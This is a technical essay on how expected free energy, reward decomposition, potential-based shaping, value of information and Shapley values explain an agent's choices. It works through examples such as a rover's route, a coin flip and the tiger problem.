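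In the 2024 version, Champion and colleagues presented this as a general limit on preferences over observations. The 2026 revision narrows the claim. Programs that use preferences over only states or only observations plan coherently, and the conflict arises when a designer needs both. But Champion and colleagues warn that one can't directly translate between the two kinds of program.

The theory behind the scores doesn't determine a single split either. Champion and colleagues find a derivation for the state-based score, which assumes that the agent reaches its preferred states, but none for the observation-based score, which contains the familiar split into information gain and pragmatic value.

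### Where the information term comes from

If information gain followed from a deeper principle, that might be a reason to prefer the split that displays it. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, looked for such a principle and didn't find one. They started from variational free energy, the quantity an active inference agent minimizes when it infers hidden states from observations, and extended it to future observations as directly as they could. They call the result the free energy of the future. It contains information gain with the opposite sign, so an agent that minimizes it pursues its preferences while learning as little as possible. Subtracting information gain from this quantity gives expected free energy:

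G = free energy of the future − information gain.

Millidge and colleagues conclude that the information term is in G "by construction". For the coin with even preferences, the free energy of the future is 0.693 for both actions, so the difference in G between them comes entirely from the subtracted information term. Without that term, the agent would have no reason to flip.

That seems to favor curiosity as the real reason, but the same paper also provides a case against it. Millidge and colleagues propose another objective, the divergence between the future an agent predicts and the future it desires, and split it into a preference term and the same information gain as in G. For the coin, this divergence equals the risk. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (de Vries, Nuijten and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that minimizes only risk as lacking information-seeking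 terms. Millidge and colleagues would therefore say that the risk-minimizing agent flips to gain information, and de Vries, Nuijten and colleagues would say that it has no drive to do so, even though the two groups agree on every number.

De Vries and colleagues derive G differently. They keep variational free energy as the only objective and give the agent's model "epistemic priors", which make some plans and outcomes more probable in advance. One of these priors gives each plan a weight of *e* raised to the entropy of its predicted states. The others favor states that produce predictable observations, and observations that teach the agent about its model. With these priors, the free energy equals the expected G plus a complexity term, which measures how far the agent's predictions depart from its model.

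For the coin, the entropy prior gives flipping a weight of e^0.693 = 2 and placing a weight of 1, so with everything else equal, the agent flips two times in three. A habit with probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 would produce the same odds in an otherwise indifferent agent. The agent recalculates the entropy prior as its beliefs change, whereas a habit can stay fixed. Still, whether a term counts as part of the agent's score or its prior depends on how someone writes the equations. The theorem also can't show that information-seeking follows from inference, because de Vries and colleagues chose the priors that would produce G.

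Two breakdowns can also define the same term differently. The 2025 paper *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* defines ambiguity as the uncertainty of an observation given the state. A 2026 paper with the same title, by Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, defines it as the uncertainty given both the state and the model's parameters. One test in the 2026 paper is a maze where a cue reveals which of two arms holds the reward, and observations everywhere else are random. The rewarded arm is a parameter in the model. By the 2025 definition, a step at the cue is as ambiguous as any other, because the agent doesn't yet know what the cue will show, and its advantage over a step elsewhere is 0.693 nats of novelty. By the 2026 definition, the step at the cue also has 0.693 nats less ambiguity, so its advantage is twice as large and half of it comes from lower ambiguity.

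The number of terms also depends on the model. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing*, a follow-up from October 2026, uses four epistemic priors. It has separate priors for learning how states produce observations and how states change, so a breakdown built on it would list two reasons where de Vries and colleagues have one.

### Moving reward between components

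Reward decomposition has the same problem in a simpler form. Adding any amount to one reward component and subtracting the same amount from another doesn't change the total reward, the agent's overall Q-values or its best policy, but it can change the reward difference explanation (RDX).

The rover prefers the bridge to the detour by 1, the sum of +3 for fuel, −1 for crashes and −1 for treasure. Suppose a designer records 3 of the detour's 4 units of fuel cost under crashes. The detour's parts become −1 for fuel, −3 for crashes and 10 for treasure, which still add up to 6. The RDX becomes 0 for fuel, +2 for crashes and −1 for treasure. According to the MSX, the rover now takes the bridge to avoid crashes, even though all the danger is on the bridge. The drQ learning rule would converge to these parts just as it would to the original ones, because its guarantee holds for any rewards the designer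 supplies.

Some transfers do no harm to a contrast. They involve potential-based shaping, a way of adding rewards that help an agent learn without changing its best policy. Badly chosen shaping rewards can distract an agent from its task. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a soccer-playing agent that earns a reward for touching the ball and learns to touch it over and over instead of trying to win. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) avoided this by giving every state a number, its potential Φ, and rewarding only the discounted change in potential:

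F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2011) points out that an agent can't gain from going around in a circle under potential-based shaping. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that this shaping preserves the ranking of all policies by their returns, not just the best policy.

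For an RDX, the useful property concerns the shaping component's own Q-value. Let the episode start in state *s* with action *a*, continue under any policy, and end after T steps in state s_T. Then

Q_F(s, a) = E[ Σ_t γ^t (γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)) ], with *t* running from 0 to T − 1,

= E[ γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s) + γ²Φ(s_2) − γΦ(s_1) + … + γ^TΦ(s_T) − γ^(T−1)Φ(s_{T−1}) ]

= E[ γ^TΦ(s_T) ] − Φ(s).

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the potential is zero when the episode ends, only −Φ(s) is left. This term doesn't depend on the action, so the shaping bar in an RDX is zero for every pair of actions. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the same shift in learning, where an agent without shaping chooses actions with the same probabilities as an agent with shaping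 if Φ(s) is added to all its initial Q-values.

The result holds for the rover. Suppose the potential is 5 at the fork, 8 at the far bank and 0 at the end of the trip, with no discounting. The detour earns 8 − 5 = 3 for reaching the bank and 0 − 8 = −8 for ending the trip there, a total of −5. The bridge also earns −5, whether it holds (3 − 8) or gives way (0 − 5). This shared total is minus the potential of the fork.

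This also shows which transfers between components leave explanations unchanged. Moving the shaping reward from treasure to fuel changes the bridge's fuel part from −1 to −6 and its treasure part from 9 to 14. It changes the detour's parts by the same amounts, so the RDX stays at +3, −1 and −1. Conversely, if a transfer leaves every RDX unchanged under a given policy, its Q-value must be some number g(s) that is the same for all actions in a state. The expected amount moved at each step is then g(s) minus the discounted expected value of g(s′), which is potential-based shaping with Φ = −g. A chart of one action's parts therefore depends on more arbitrary choices than a chart of the differences between two actions, although the differences still depend on where the designer records each reward.

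### Why the Lunar Lander bars weren't zero

In the Lunar Lander study, the shaping rewards for speed and distance dominated the MSX near the landing pad. With exact potential-based shaping and correct Q-values, the bars for those rewards would have been zero. So either the shaping wasn't exactly potential-based for that agent, or the network's estimates were wrong.

A common departure from proper shaping is to reward the plain change in potential, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), while the agent discounts future rewards. This reward equals proper shaping plus (1 − γ)Φ(s′). The proper part cancels in an RDX, but the remainder adds up to a discounted average of future potentials, which depends on the action. If γ is 0.99 and one idle step leaves the craft's potential 2 points lower for the next 50 steps, the shaping bar is 0.01 × 2 × (1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99^49), or about 0.8, which is four times the crash bar of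 0.2 in the earlier Lunar Lander example.

The other departure is a potential that isn't zero when the episode ends. The term γ^TΦ(s_T) then stays in the Q-value, so an action that leads to a slow, upright final state gets more shaping reward than one that leads to a crash. Anyone with the simulator's code can check for both departures by seeing whether the discount factor multiplies the new potential and whether the potential is zero on the last step. If neither departure is present, a non-zero shaping bar is an estimation error, so it can be used to test the network.

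### Learned components and splits by time

The agent can learn the components instead of having the designer choose them. Lin, Yang and colleagues, in *RD2* (2020), train a network to split a reward when it sees only the total. They begin with splits that are complete but useless, such as half the reward in each component, or the whole reward in one and nothing in the other. They prefer splits in which the components together depend on as little state information as possible, and no component depends only on information another one already uses.

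One test used a small grid where finding treasure gives a reward of 2 and touching a monster gives −2. The network learned to separate the two rewards. When the agent found the treasure and hit the monster in the same step, the total reward was 0, but the network predicted 1.92 for one component and −1.84 for the other. In the Atari game UpNDown, it separated the reward for jumping on a car from the reward for hitting a flag.

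The criterion still doesn't determine a single answer. Lin and colleagues note that swapping the two components gives an equally good split, so a person has to supply the labels. A more serious problem is that both components in the grid need the agent's own position, so adding any function of that position to the treasure component and subtracting it from the monster component changes neither list of inputs. The new split is just as good by this criterion, but it changes the RDX unless the function is potential-based. The network came close to the intended split in this test, but the criterion alone doesn't explain why.

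A split by time step needs no extra labels because the steps themselves serve as labels. In Ruggeri and colleagues' breakdown of the rover's choice, the first step favors the bridge by 2, because the combined penalty for fuel and crashes is 2 on the bridge and 4 on the detour. The second step favors the detour by 1, because the rover is more likely to reach the treasure that way. "It chose the bridge because the near-term penalties are lower" is as correct as "it chose the bridge to save fuel".

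But shaping cancels only in the total, not at each step. With the potentials above, the bridge's shaping reward averages 2.2 on the first step and −7.2 on the second, against 3 and −8 for the detour. The bridge therefore gets 0.8 less than the detour on the first step and 0.8 more on the second, which reduces its advantage on the first step from 2 to 1.2 and its disadvantage on the second from 1 to 0.2. A breakdown that stops after one step shows a shaping disadvantage for the bridge that the second step would have cancelled.

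### Do fixed labels or the code settle the matter?

A defender of these methods can reply that nobody has to consider every possible split. The designer named the components before the agent made any choice, so nobody picked the labels to justify a particular decision. This reply is strong when people can independently measure what a label refers to. A fuel gauge would show that the detour uses 4 units of fuel, and a crash report would show that it never causes a crash, so anyone who checked could see that the labels in the altered rover breakdown don't match events.

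The reply is weaker for shaping rewards, which have no gauge, and for expected free energy. Information gain, risk and entropy all had fixed definitions before the agent flipped its coin, and each measures the quantity it is defined to measure. Committing to one split in advance and using it for every choice prevents an operator from cherry-picking, but another operator who committed to a different split would still give different reasons for the same behaviour.

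Another reply is that the right breakdown is the one the program computes. This works well for a drQ agent, which chooses by adding up its stored components. If it had stored different components, it would have done a different calculation, so a different explanation would be reasonable.

For the coin, though, this reply makes the official reason for the flip depend on how the code is written. A programmer could replace risk plus ambiguity with the equivalent formula in terms of information gain and pragmatic value. The agent would make the same choices in every situation, but the reason given for the flip would change from wanting an even mix to wanting information. That is acceptable in a report on the software, but it is a poor answer for someone who wants to know what the agent is trying to achieve.

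Some programs also don't compute the parts separately. In their maze test, Nuijten and colleagues adjust a table of joint probabilities over 5,000 optimization steps to minimize a single quantity. The agent visited the cue in all 200 episodes with the epistemic priors and in none without them, so the priors matter as a group, but the comparison doesn't show how much each one contributed. The published formula for this agent also leaves out the prior for ambiguity, although the text describes the full set. Anyone explaining the agent's choices would have to check the code to find out which terms it used.

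Changing the situation instead of the formula gives an answer that doesn't depend on the split. Suppose someone covers the coin, so that the agent's readings are random whatever it does. An agent with the observation-based score becomes indifferent between flipping and placing under both of its splits. An agent with the state-based score still prefers to flip, by the same 0.693 as before, so learning the result can't be its reason. An operator can therefore tell the two agents apart by checking whether each still prefers to flip when the coin is covered.

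## How does each method explain an action taken to gain information?

The agent that flipped a coin had no use for what it learned, but agents more often gather information because a later decision depends on it, as when the rover photographs a bridge before crossing. Expected free energy has a term for information, which a plain reward decomposition lacks. In a standard test problem, that term can count for gathering information, against it or not at all, depending on how far ahead the agent plans.

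### The tiger problem in rewards

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes an agent facing two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a treasure behind the other. At the start, the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door. Finding the treasure gives a reward of 10, and finding the tiger gives −100. The agent can also listen, which gives −1, and it hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. In the paper, the tiger moves to a random door after each opening and play continues, but in the version used here, the game ends when a door opens.

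Suppose the agent's policy is to listen once and then open the door away from the sound. Compare this with opening a door at once:

Q(listen) = −1 + 0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × (−100) = −7.5

Q(open) = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−100) = −45

The reward difference explanation (RDX) for listening rather than opening a door is treasure +3.5, tiger +35 and listening −1, for a margin of 37.5. No bar is labelled information, because the agent receives no reward for knowing where the tiger is. The value of listening appears in the treasure and tiger bars, because the agent will choose a better door after hearing the sound. If its policy were to open the left door whatever it heard, both bars would be zero and only the −1 for listening would remain.

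Kaelbling and colleagues consider it important that their framework does not separate actions that gain information from actions that change the world, because every action generally does both. For example, a robot that drives into a dead end learns from the crash that the way is blocked.

The RDX is complete, accurate and contrastive, but it doesn't explain how listening helps. An operator who didn't know the game could take "tiger +35" to mean that listening scares the tiger away.

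A better policy makes the bars larger without changing this. Without discounting, the best policy in this version is to keep listening until the agent has heard the tiger three more times on one side than on the other. Under that policy, listening first is worth 9.95 for treasure, −0.55 for the tiger and −4.24 for all the listening, or 5.16 in total. The RDX against opening at once is then +4.95, +49.45 and −4.24. (In the original version, with discounting and a new tiger after every door, Kaelbling and colleagues found that a lead of two is enough. If hearing is only 65% accurate, the agent needs a lead of five.)

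### The same choice in expected free energy

Expected free energy (EFE) can score the same actions if each log-preference is the reward divided by 10, which makes treasure worth 1, the tiger −10 and listening −0.1. The constant that makes the preferences add up to 1 is the same for both actions, so it can be left out.

Listening reduces the agent's uncertainty from ln 2 = 0.693 nats to 0.423 on average, which is an information gain of 0.270. Opening a door gains the full 0.693, because whatever is behind it reveals where the tiger is. For an agent that looks one step ahead, the scores are:

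| | Listen | Open | Listen minus open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic value | −0.10 | −4.50 | +4.40 |
| Information gain | 0.27 | 0.69 | −0.42 |
| Total (−G) | 0.17 | −3.81 | +3.98 |

The agent listens because opening a door is so likely to end badly, even though it would learn more by opening one. Information therefore counts against listening when the two actions are compared. If an operator sees only the first column, however, information looks like the reason for listening, because it is the only term in that action's favor.

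Replacing the sound with random noise confirms this. Listening then gains no information, but it still beats opening by 3.71. In the reward-based comparison, however, listening once to the noise and then opening a door is worth −46, while opening at once is worth −45, so an agent choosing between these two options would switch to opening at once.

An agent that looks only one step ahead can choose to listen without an information term. Kaelbling and colleagues show that a reward-maximizing agent with one step left also listens when it is very uncertain, even though it can never use what it hears. Listening gives a reward of −1, whereas opening a door at random gives −45 on average.

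The information term never changes what the one-step agent does in this game. After one sound, the agent assigns a probability of 0.85 to the tiger being on that side. Listening again then scores 0.05 and opening the other door scores −0.23. Without information gain, the scores are −0.10 and −0.65, so the agent listens again in both cases. Once it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other, its confidence is 0.97 and opening scores higher with or without the term. Waiting for this lead before opening a door earns 3.99 on average, less than the best policy's 5.16 but far more than listening only once.

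What happens after a door opens also affects whether the information bar favors listening. If the tiger moves to a random door, as in the original problem, opening a door reveals nothing about where the tiger will be next. The information bar then changes from −0.42 to +0.27, although the agent listens in both versions.

### Looking further ahead

The EFE agent now plans two steps. After a door opens, any remaining step has a neutral outcome with a log-preference of 0, so that plans of different lengths can be compared.

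An agent that plans fixed sequences has to decide in advance which door to open. "Listen, then open left" has the same chance of finding the tiger as "open left", because the agent can't change its choice of door after hearing the sound. The only disadvantage of listening first is the −0.10 penalty, and the only reason to prefer it is the extra 0.27 nats of information.

The information gains in this sequence add up to 0.270 + 0.693 = 0.963 nats, more than the 0.693 nats the agent could learn. The standard formula predicts the state at the second step as if the agent had not heard the sound, so it counts the same information twice. This resembles the double counting of the rover's two photographs, but the overlap here is between time steps instead of observation channels.

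An agent that plans for what it will believe after hearing the sound can open the door opposite the sound. Listening then gains 0.270 nats and opening the door gains the remaining 0.423, for the same total of 0.693 nats as opening a door at once. The information bar is zero, so the remaining differences are the reward differences divided by 10.

| Comparison of listening with opening | Treasure | Tiger | Listening | Information | Margin |
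|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards divided by 10 | +0.35 | +3.50 | −0.10 | – | +3.75 |
| EFE, one step | −0.50 | +5.00 | −0.10 | −0.42 | +3.98 |
| EFE, fixed two-step sequence | 0 | 0 | −0.10 | +0.27 | +0.17 |
| EFE, two steps, responding to the sound | +0.35 | +3.50 | −0.10 | 0 | +3.75 |

The three EFE rows use the same preferences and the same model of the tiger. To tell from a breakdown whether information decided the choice, an operator also needs to know how far ahead the agent planned and whether its plans could respond to observations.

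Sophisticated inference, which plans over future beliefs, requires a lot of computation. De Vries, Nuijten and colleagues explain that its search tree grows combinatorially with the planning horizon, although dynamic programming can reduce the computation. An agent with limited computing time may therefore have to use the kind of planning that makes its information term hardest to interpret.

### Value of information and information gain

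In decision theory, the sound's worth in later rewards is called the value of information. In 1966, Ronald Howard defined it for a single decision as the amount of reward a decision maker would give up to resolve the uncertainty. If the agent must open a door, perfect information would raise its expected reward from −45 to 10, so that information is worth 55. One imperfect sound raises it to −6.5, so the sound is worth 38.5 before subtracting the penalty for listening. This equals the sum of the treasure and tiger bars in the first RDX.

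Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, extends this definition to agents that make many decisions. The agent's belief *b* becomes the state, and the best policy has the Q-values

Q(b, a) = R(b, a) + γ Σ_o P(o | b, a) V(b_o),

where R(b, a) is the expected immediate reward, b_o is the belief after observing *o*, and V is the value of the best action from there. A planner that ignores future observations replaces the sum with V(b̄), where b̄ is the belief the agent would have if it observed nothing. The difference between the two Q-values is the value of information, and it can never be negative. For the tiger, with a door to be opened on the second step, Q(listen) is −7.5 with the sound and −46 without it, which again gives 38.5.

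This calculation supplies the step missing from the RDX. A program could report that listening reduces the reward by 1 and that the information is worth 38.5, of which 35 comes from avoiding the tiger and 3.5 from finding the treasure. To do this, it would need to evaluate each action a second time, as if the agent had to choose its later actions without observing anything, which an ordinary drQ agent does not do.

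Active inference papers sometimes use "value of information" and "information gain" interchangeably. *The graphical brain*, for example, lists the first as another name for the second and cites Howard. But the two quantities have different units and can change independently. If the penalty for opening the tiger's door were 1,000 instead of 100, the value of the sound would rise from 38.5 to 353.5, while its information gain would stay at 0.270 nats.

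Information can also be worth nothing. Suppose the agent can walk away from both doors for a reward of 0. After one sound, opening the better door is still worth −6.5, so the agent would walk away whatever it heard, and the sound has no value on its own. A second sound can change the agent's choice, because the two agree 74.5% of the time and opening the other door is then worth 6.68. Listening twice and opening a door only if the sounds agree earns 2.98 on average, including the penalties for listening. Yet the first sound has an information gain of 0.270 nats whether or not the agent can listen again.

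Wei proves that an observation's information gain limits its value. If an agent ignores future observations and its rewards lie within ±R_max, the advantage of taking one more observation into account is at most R_max √(2 × information gain) / (1 − γ). If the tiger agent has one decision left after the sound, the corresponding limit is 100 × √0.541, or about 74, while the actual advantage is 38.5. An observation with no information gain therefore has no value, but a large information gain doesn't guarantee a large value.

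Wei then interprets EFE as a way to approximate the best policy. The agent plans as if it will observe nothing, which undervalues observations, and the information gain partly corrects for this. In the tiger example, the sound is worth 38.5 in reward, or 3.85 in log-preferences, but the information gain adds only 0.27.

The main theorem gives upper limits on how much reward two planners lose compared with the best policy. The limit is lower for the EFE planner than for one that ignores information. This doesn't show that the EFE planner loses less, since its loss could be near its limit while the other planner's is far below its own. The theorem also assumes that every action the planners take gains at least 2 nats, which Wei calls conservative. The tiger problem can't satisfy this assumption because there are only 0.693 nats to learn in the whole game. Gaining 2 nats even once requires at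 least eight possible states.

Some supporters of active inference reject the idea that information is valuable only if it leads to a later reward. *Regimes of Expectations* argues that theories based on utility leave out the fact that resolving uncertainty "is, in and of itself, valuable". *Resolving uncertainty on the fly*, which models driving, is closer to Howard's view because it treats information as something that can "open up" plans that lead to preferred outcomes, as when a driver checks the rear-view mirror before overtaking. The formula for EFE, however, counts information whether or not it opens up such plans.

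Suppose the agent's model also includes the tiger's sex, and the agent can look at a photograph that reveals it, but doing so lowers its reward by 1. Looking gains 0.693 nats of information and lowers the log-preference term by 0.1, so an EFE agent will look before choosing a door, while an agent that maximizes reward never will. Here the information bar explains the choice simply and correctly, because information is the only reason to look.

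Wei notes that sophisticated inference has this tendency too. It already accounts for the value of observations by planning over future beliefs, and then adds information gain, so the agent may collect more information than its task requires. How much more depends on the scale of the preferences. If log-preferences are λ times the reward, one nat is worth 1/λ units of reward. With λ at 0.1, the agent would give up as much as 6.93 units of reward for the photograph. With λ at 1, it would give up at most 0.693, so it would decline the photograph if taking it reduced the reward by 1.

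A very small λ can lead an agent to take dangerous actions to gain information. If the log-preferences are the rewards divided by 200, the one-step agent's pragmatic advantage for listening falls to 0.22, while the information advantage of opening is still 0.42. So the agent opens a door at random to find out where the tiger is. A breakdown of that choice would correctly identify information as the reason and show a designer that the preferences are too weak for the danger.

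### When information gain is the same for every action

For an agent that responds to what it hears, any two plans that end with opening a door have the same total expected information gain, because an open door reveals everything. The gain therefore cancels when the plans are compared. If the hidden state doesn't change, an action's expected information gain is the agent's current uncertainty minus its expected uncertainty afterwards. Without discounting, this gain is a potential-based shaping reward whose potential is the negative of the uncertainty. Its total depends only on the uncertainty at the start and at the end, so the information bar is zero whenever both options leave the agent equally uncertain at the end.

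In some models, such as linear Gaussian ones, information gain cancels at every step. In a linear Gaussian model, states and observations depend linearly on the previous state, with normally distributed noise. Engineers often use these models for tracking and control. *On Epistemics in Expected Free Energy for Linear Gaussian State Space Models* (Koudahl, Kouw and de Vries, 2021) proves that minimizing EFE in them is the same as minimizing risk, because the rest of the score is constant.

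The simplest case is a rover on a straight road that can only add a known distance to its position. Let Σ be the variance of its predicted position and R the variance of its sensor's noise. The information gain is

½ ln((Σ + R) / R).

The distance driven does not appear in this formula. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (Corva, 2026) gives a worked example in which Σ is 2 and R is 1, so staying put and moving 2 units both gain ½ ln 3 = 0.55 nats. The breakdown for either action shows a sizeable information term, but the term can't explain why the agent chose one over the other. Likewise, the treasure at the end of both of the rover's routes can't explain which route it chose.

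Actions can affect information gain if they change the spread of the predicted state as well as its average. Koudahl and colleagues consider actions that multiply the state instead of adding to it. If the variance of the rover's position starts at 1 and each movement adds 1 to it, an action that doubles the position gives Σ = 5 and an information gain of 0.90 nats, compared with 0.55 nats for an action that leaves the position unchanged. They find that an agent pursuing information alone will explore in such a model, but an agent that minimizes the full EFE still doesn't.

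Information gain and risk overlap. *Inferring What to Do (And What Not to)* points out that both contain the uncertainty of the predicted observations, and describes exploration and exploitation as "overlapping as opposed to additive imperatives". In the doubling example, the split into information gain and pragmatic value attributes 0.35 nats to information gain. The split into risk and ambiguity assigns the whole difference to risk, because the sensor is equally noisy everywhere. An operator who uses the first split could therefore report curiosity in an agent that is mathematically equivalent to one that only minimizes risk.

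Corva makes the information gain differ between actions again by letting the sensor's accuracy depend on the agent's position, as when someone walks closer to a sign to read it. If the noise variance is 1 plus the square of the position, staying at 0 still gains 0.55 nats, but moving to 2 raises the variance to 5 and cuts the gain to ½ ln(7/5) = 0.17 nats. Corva's agent evaluates the noise only at its predicted position, even though it is unsure where it will be. The two figures therefore accurately describe the agent's calculation but only approximate how much it would learn.

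Control engineers reached the same distinction decades earlier. As Corva recounts, Alexander Feldbaum observed that a controller may have to steer a system and probe it at the same time. Yaakov Bar-Shalom and Edison Tse later made this precise by asking whether the controller's actions can change how accurately it will estimate the state. If they can't, and the system is linear with quadratic costs, the best controller can act as if its estimate were exact. In that case, neither reward differences nor information gain gives a reason to prefer one action over another for learning.

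### Exploration bonuses as reward components

Reinforcement learning agents can have an information bar too. Researchers often add a bonus for exploring to an agent's reward, and Millidge and colleagues note that expected information gain has repeatedly been used as this bonus. *Active Inference with People* (2026) similarly describes how an adaptive experiment, in which each question is chosen for what its answer is likely to teach, can be treated as a decision problem with information gain as the reward.

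The proof that the parts of a Q-value add up applies to any reward component, including a reward for information. If the tiger agent earns 10 per nat and plans over its beliefs, it compares the same quantities as the EFE agent that responds to the sound, multiplied by 10. Its RDX is treasure +3.5, tiger +35, listening −1 and information 0. The presence of an information term therefore doesn't distinguish the two methods. The explanation depends on whether and how the designer included information in the score.

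A small change to the bonus changes the explanation. If the designer gives a bonus for what the agent learns by listening but not for what it learns by opening a door, the information bar becomes +2.7. The bar would still be labeled "information" and the agent would still listen, so someone reading the chart would need to know which observations receive the bonus.

Wei also describes a family of problems, called active sensing or ρ-POMDPs, in which the reward depends directly on the agent's beliefs. For example, the agent might earn more reward at each step for being certain. An RDX would then show how much one action improves the agent's future certainty, which isn't the same as how much the agent would learn. An agent that already knows where the tiger is can keep earning a reward for certainty, but it has no information left to gain.

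Bonuses that change during training are harder to explain. A common kind shrinks with each visit to a state, so the same action in the same state brings a smaller bonus later in training. drQ's convergence theorem assumes that the reward depends only on the state and the action, so it doesn't cover such a bonus unless the visit counts are part of the state. An information gain computed from the agent's beliefs avoids this problem if the belief is used as the state. In the tiger problem, the belief depends only on how many more times the agent has heard the tiger on one side than on the other, so a small table of values is enough.

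Designers may also switch a bonus off after training. The deployed agent's choices then have no information component, even if the agent learned where to look for treasure only because the bonus rewarded it for exploring there.

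## What do Shapley values guarantee about an agent's choice?

We need a rule to divide the information from two overlapping observations, such as the rover's two photographs, between them. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is the only rule that satisfies four conditions of fairness, so it is often presented as the principled way to explain a model. But the conditions apply to a game that someone must first define, and an agent's choice can be turned into a game in several ways.

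### Players, coalitions and axioms

A coalition game has a set F of *n* players and a function v, which assigns a value v(C) to every group, or coalition, C of players. The Shapley value of player *i* is the average amount that *i* adds when the players join one at a time in random order:

φ_i = Σ_C [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C with i) − v(C) ],

where C runs over the coalitions that don't contain *i*. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, give the example of a parliament where two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. A coalition is worth 1 if it has a majority and 0 otherwise. Whichever party joins second creates the majority, so each party has a Shapley value of 1/3, including the one with 2 seats.

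The four conditions, or axioms, are:

- Efficiency: the values add up to v(F) − v(∅), the difference between having all the players and having none. This is a form of completeness.
- Linearity: if a game is a weighted sum of two others, each player's value is the same weighted sum of its values in those two.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition have the same value.
- Nullity: a player who adds nothing to any coalition has a value of zero.

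Nullity does not follow from efficiency, linearity and symmetry, although Beechey and colleagues write that it does. Dividing the total equally among all players satisfies those three axioms but gives a share to players who contribute nothing.

Suppose the rover has two identical sensors that show without error whether the bridge is sound or rotten, and both conditions are equally likely. Either sensor alone gives 0.693 nats of information, and so do both together. The sensor counted first adds 0.693 nats and the other adds nothing, so averaging over the two orders gives each a Shapley value of 0.347. The same rule gives 0.093 to each of the two imperfect photographs from the earlier example, which together gave 0.186 nats.

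The values now add up, but they no longer show how the sensors depend on each other. If the sensors were replaced with a coded message and its key, which give no information separately and 0.693 nats together, the message and the key would also get 0.347 each. Yet the rover would lose no information if one of the identical sensors were removed, and all 0.693 nats if the key were removed. An operator can't tell from the two equal values which situation the rover is in.

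Duplicate inputs cause another problem when an agent is trained more than once. One network may learn to use only the left sensor and another only the right, with equal performance. A ranking that is faithful to each network will then change between training runs, but ranking the sensors equally would misdescribe both networks. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves more generally that when features are collinear, meaning that some can be calculated from others, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

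### Reward components as players

Shapley values can also be calculated for reward components. Let the players be the components, and let v(C) be the margin between actions A and B when only the rewards in C count and the agent's policy stays fixed. Each component then adds the same amount, its difference Δ_c, regardless of which components joined before it. Its Shapley value is the average of these additions, so it equals Δ_c, the component's bar in the reward difference explanation (RDX). For choosing the bridge over the detour, the values are +3, −1 and −1.

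The axioms therefore support the RDX, but they add nothing to it. They also don't say that the policy should stay fixed. In the earlier junction example, A led to gold worth 10 or treasure worth 8, and B led to treasure worth 7. Suppose v(C) is instead the margin for an agent retrained on the rewards in C alone. With gold only, the margin is 10. With treasure only, it is 8 − 7 = 1. With both, it is 10 − 7 = 3. The Shapley values are then

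gold: ½ × (10 − 0) + ½ × (3 − 1) = 6

treasure: ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (3 − 10) = −3.

The RDX for the same choice was +10 and −7. Both pairs add up to 3 and satisfy all four axioms, each for its own game. The 6 is also harder to use than the 10. It is the average of what gold adds to the margin with and without treasure, so it doesn't predict the result of any single retraining. For instance, retraining without gold reduces the margin by 2.

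### Contrasts by subtraction

Most researchers who use Shapley values in reinforcement learning treat state features, the numbers that describe what the agent observes, as the players. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, define such a game for a Q-value. A coalition is a set of known features, and its value is the action's average Q-value over the states that match those features, weighted by how often the agent visits them.

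Shapley values are linear and use the same weights for every action, so a feature's Shapley value for Q(s, A) − Q(s, B) is its value for Q(s, A) minus its value for Q(s, B). Suppose that on each of the rover's trips, the treasure is worth 10 or 6 and the detour uses 4 or 2 units of fuel, independently and with equal chances. Today the treasure is worth 10 and the detour uses 4 units.

| | Q(bridge) | Q(detour) | Bridge minus detour |
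|---|---|---|---|
| Average over trips | 5.2 | 5 | +0.2 |
| Treasure | +1.8 | +2 | −0.2 |
| Length of detour | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Today | 7 | 6 | +1 |

The treasure has the largest Shapley value for each action, but these values almost cancel when the actions are compared, so the length of the detour determines the choice.

The two features account for 0.8 of today's margin of 1. The other 0.2 is the rover's average preference for the bridge, which efficiency leaves out because it covers only the difference from having no features. The values therefore explain why the rover prefers the bridge by more today than it usually does. If the rover preferred the bridge by 5 on every trip, both features would have a value of zero and would explain none of that preference. In Lipton's terms, these values include a second foil, the same agent in other states. Beechey and colleagues prove a related result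 in the 2025 framework, that every feature's contribution to the probability of an action averages zero over the states an agent visits.

### What it means to remove a feature

A trained policy takes all of its features as input, so calculating Shapley values requires an assumption about what the agent would do without some of them. Beechey and colleagues show how this assumption affects the values, using the example of a self-driving car that follows road signs. At the first junction, the sign points right and gives a distance of 10 miles, and the car turns right. Two possible agents would behave identically when they can read the whole sign. Agent A follows the arrow and picks a direction at random if it can't see one. Agent B also knows that 10 miles means right. For the probability of turning right, the arrow has a Shapley value of 0.5 for agent A and the distance has 0. For agent B,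 the arrow and the distance have 0.25 each.

If a policy doesn't specify what to do when part of a sign is missing, an analyst has to fill in the missing features. The conditional method, which Beechey and colleagues prefer, averages over states that match the known features. The car's only other junction has a sign with a left arrow and a distance of 2 miles, so a distance of 10 miles always goes with a right arrow. The arrow and the distance then each get a Shapley value of 0.25, even if the policy's code never uses the distance. The marginal method replaces a missing feature with a value drawn independently of the other features. It gives the unused distance a value of zero, but it also evaluates the policy on signs that don't exist, such as one with a right arrow and a distance of 2 miles.

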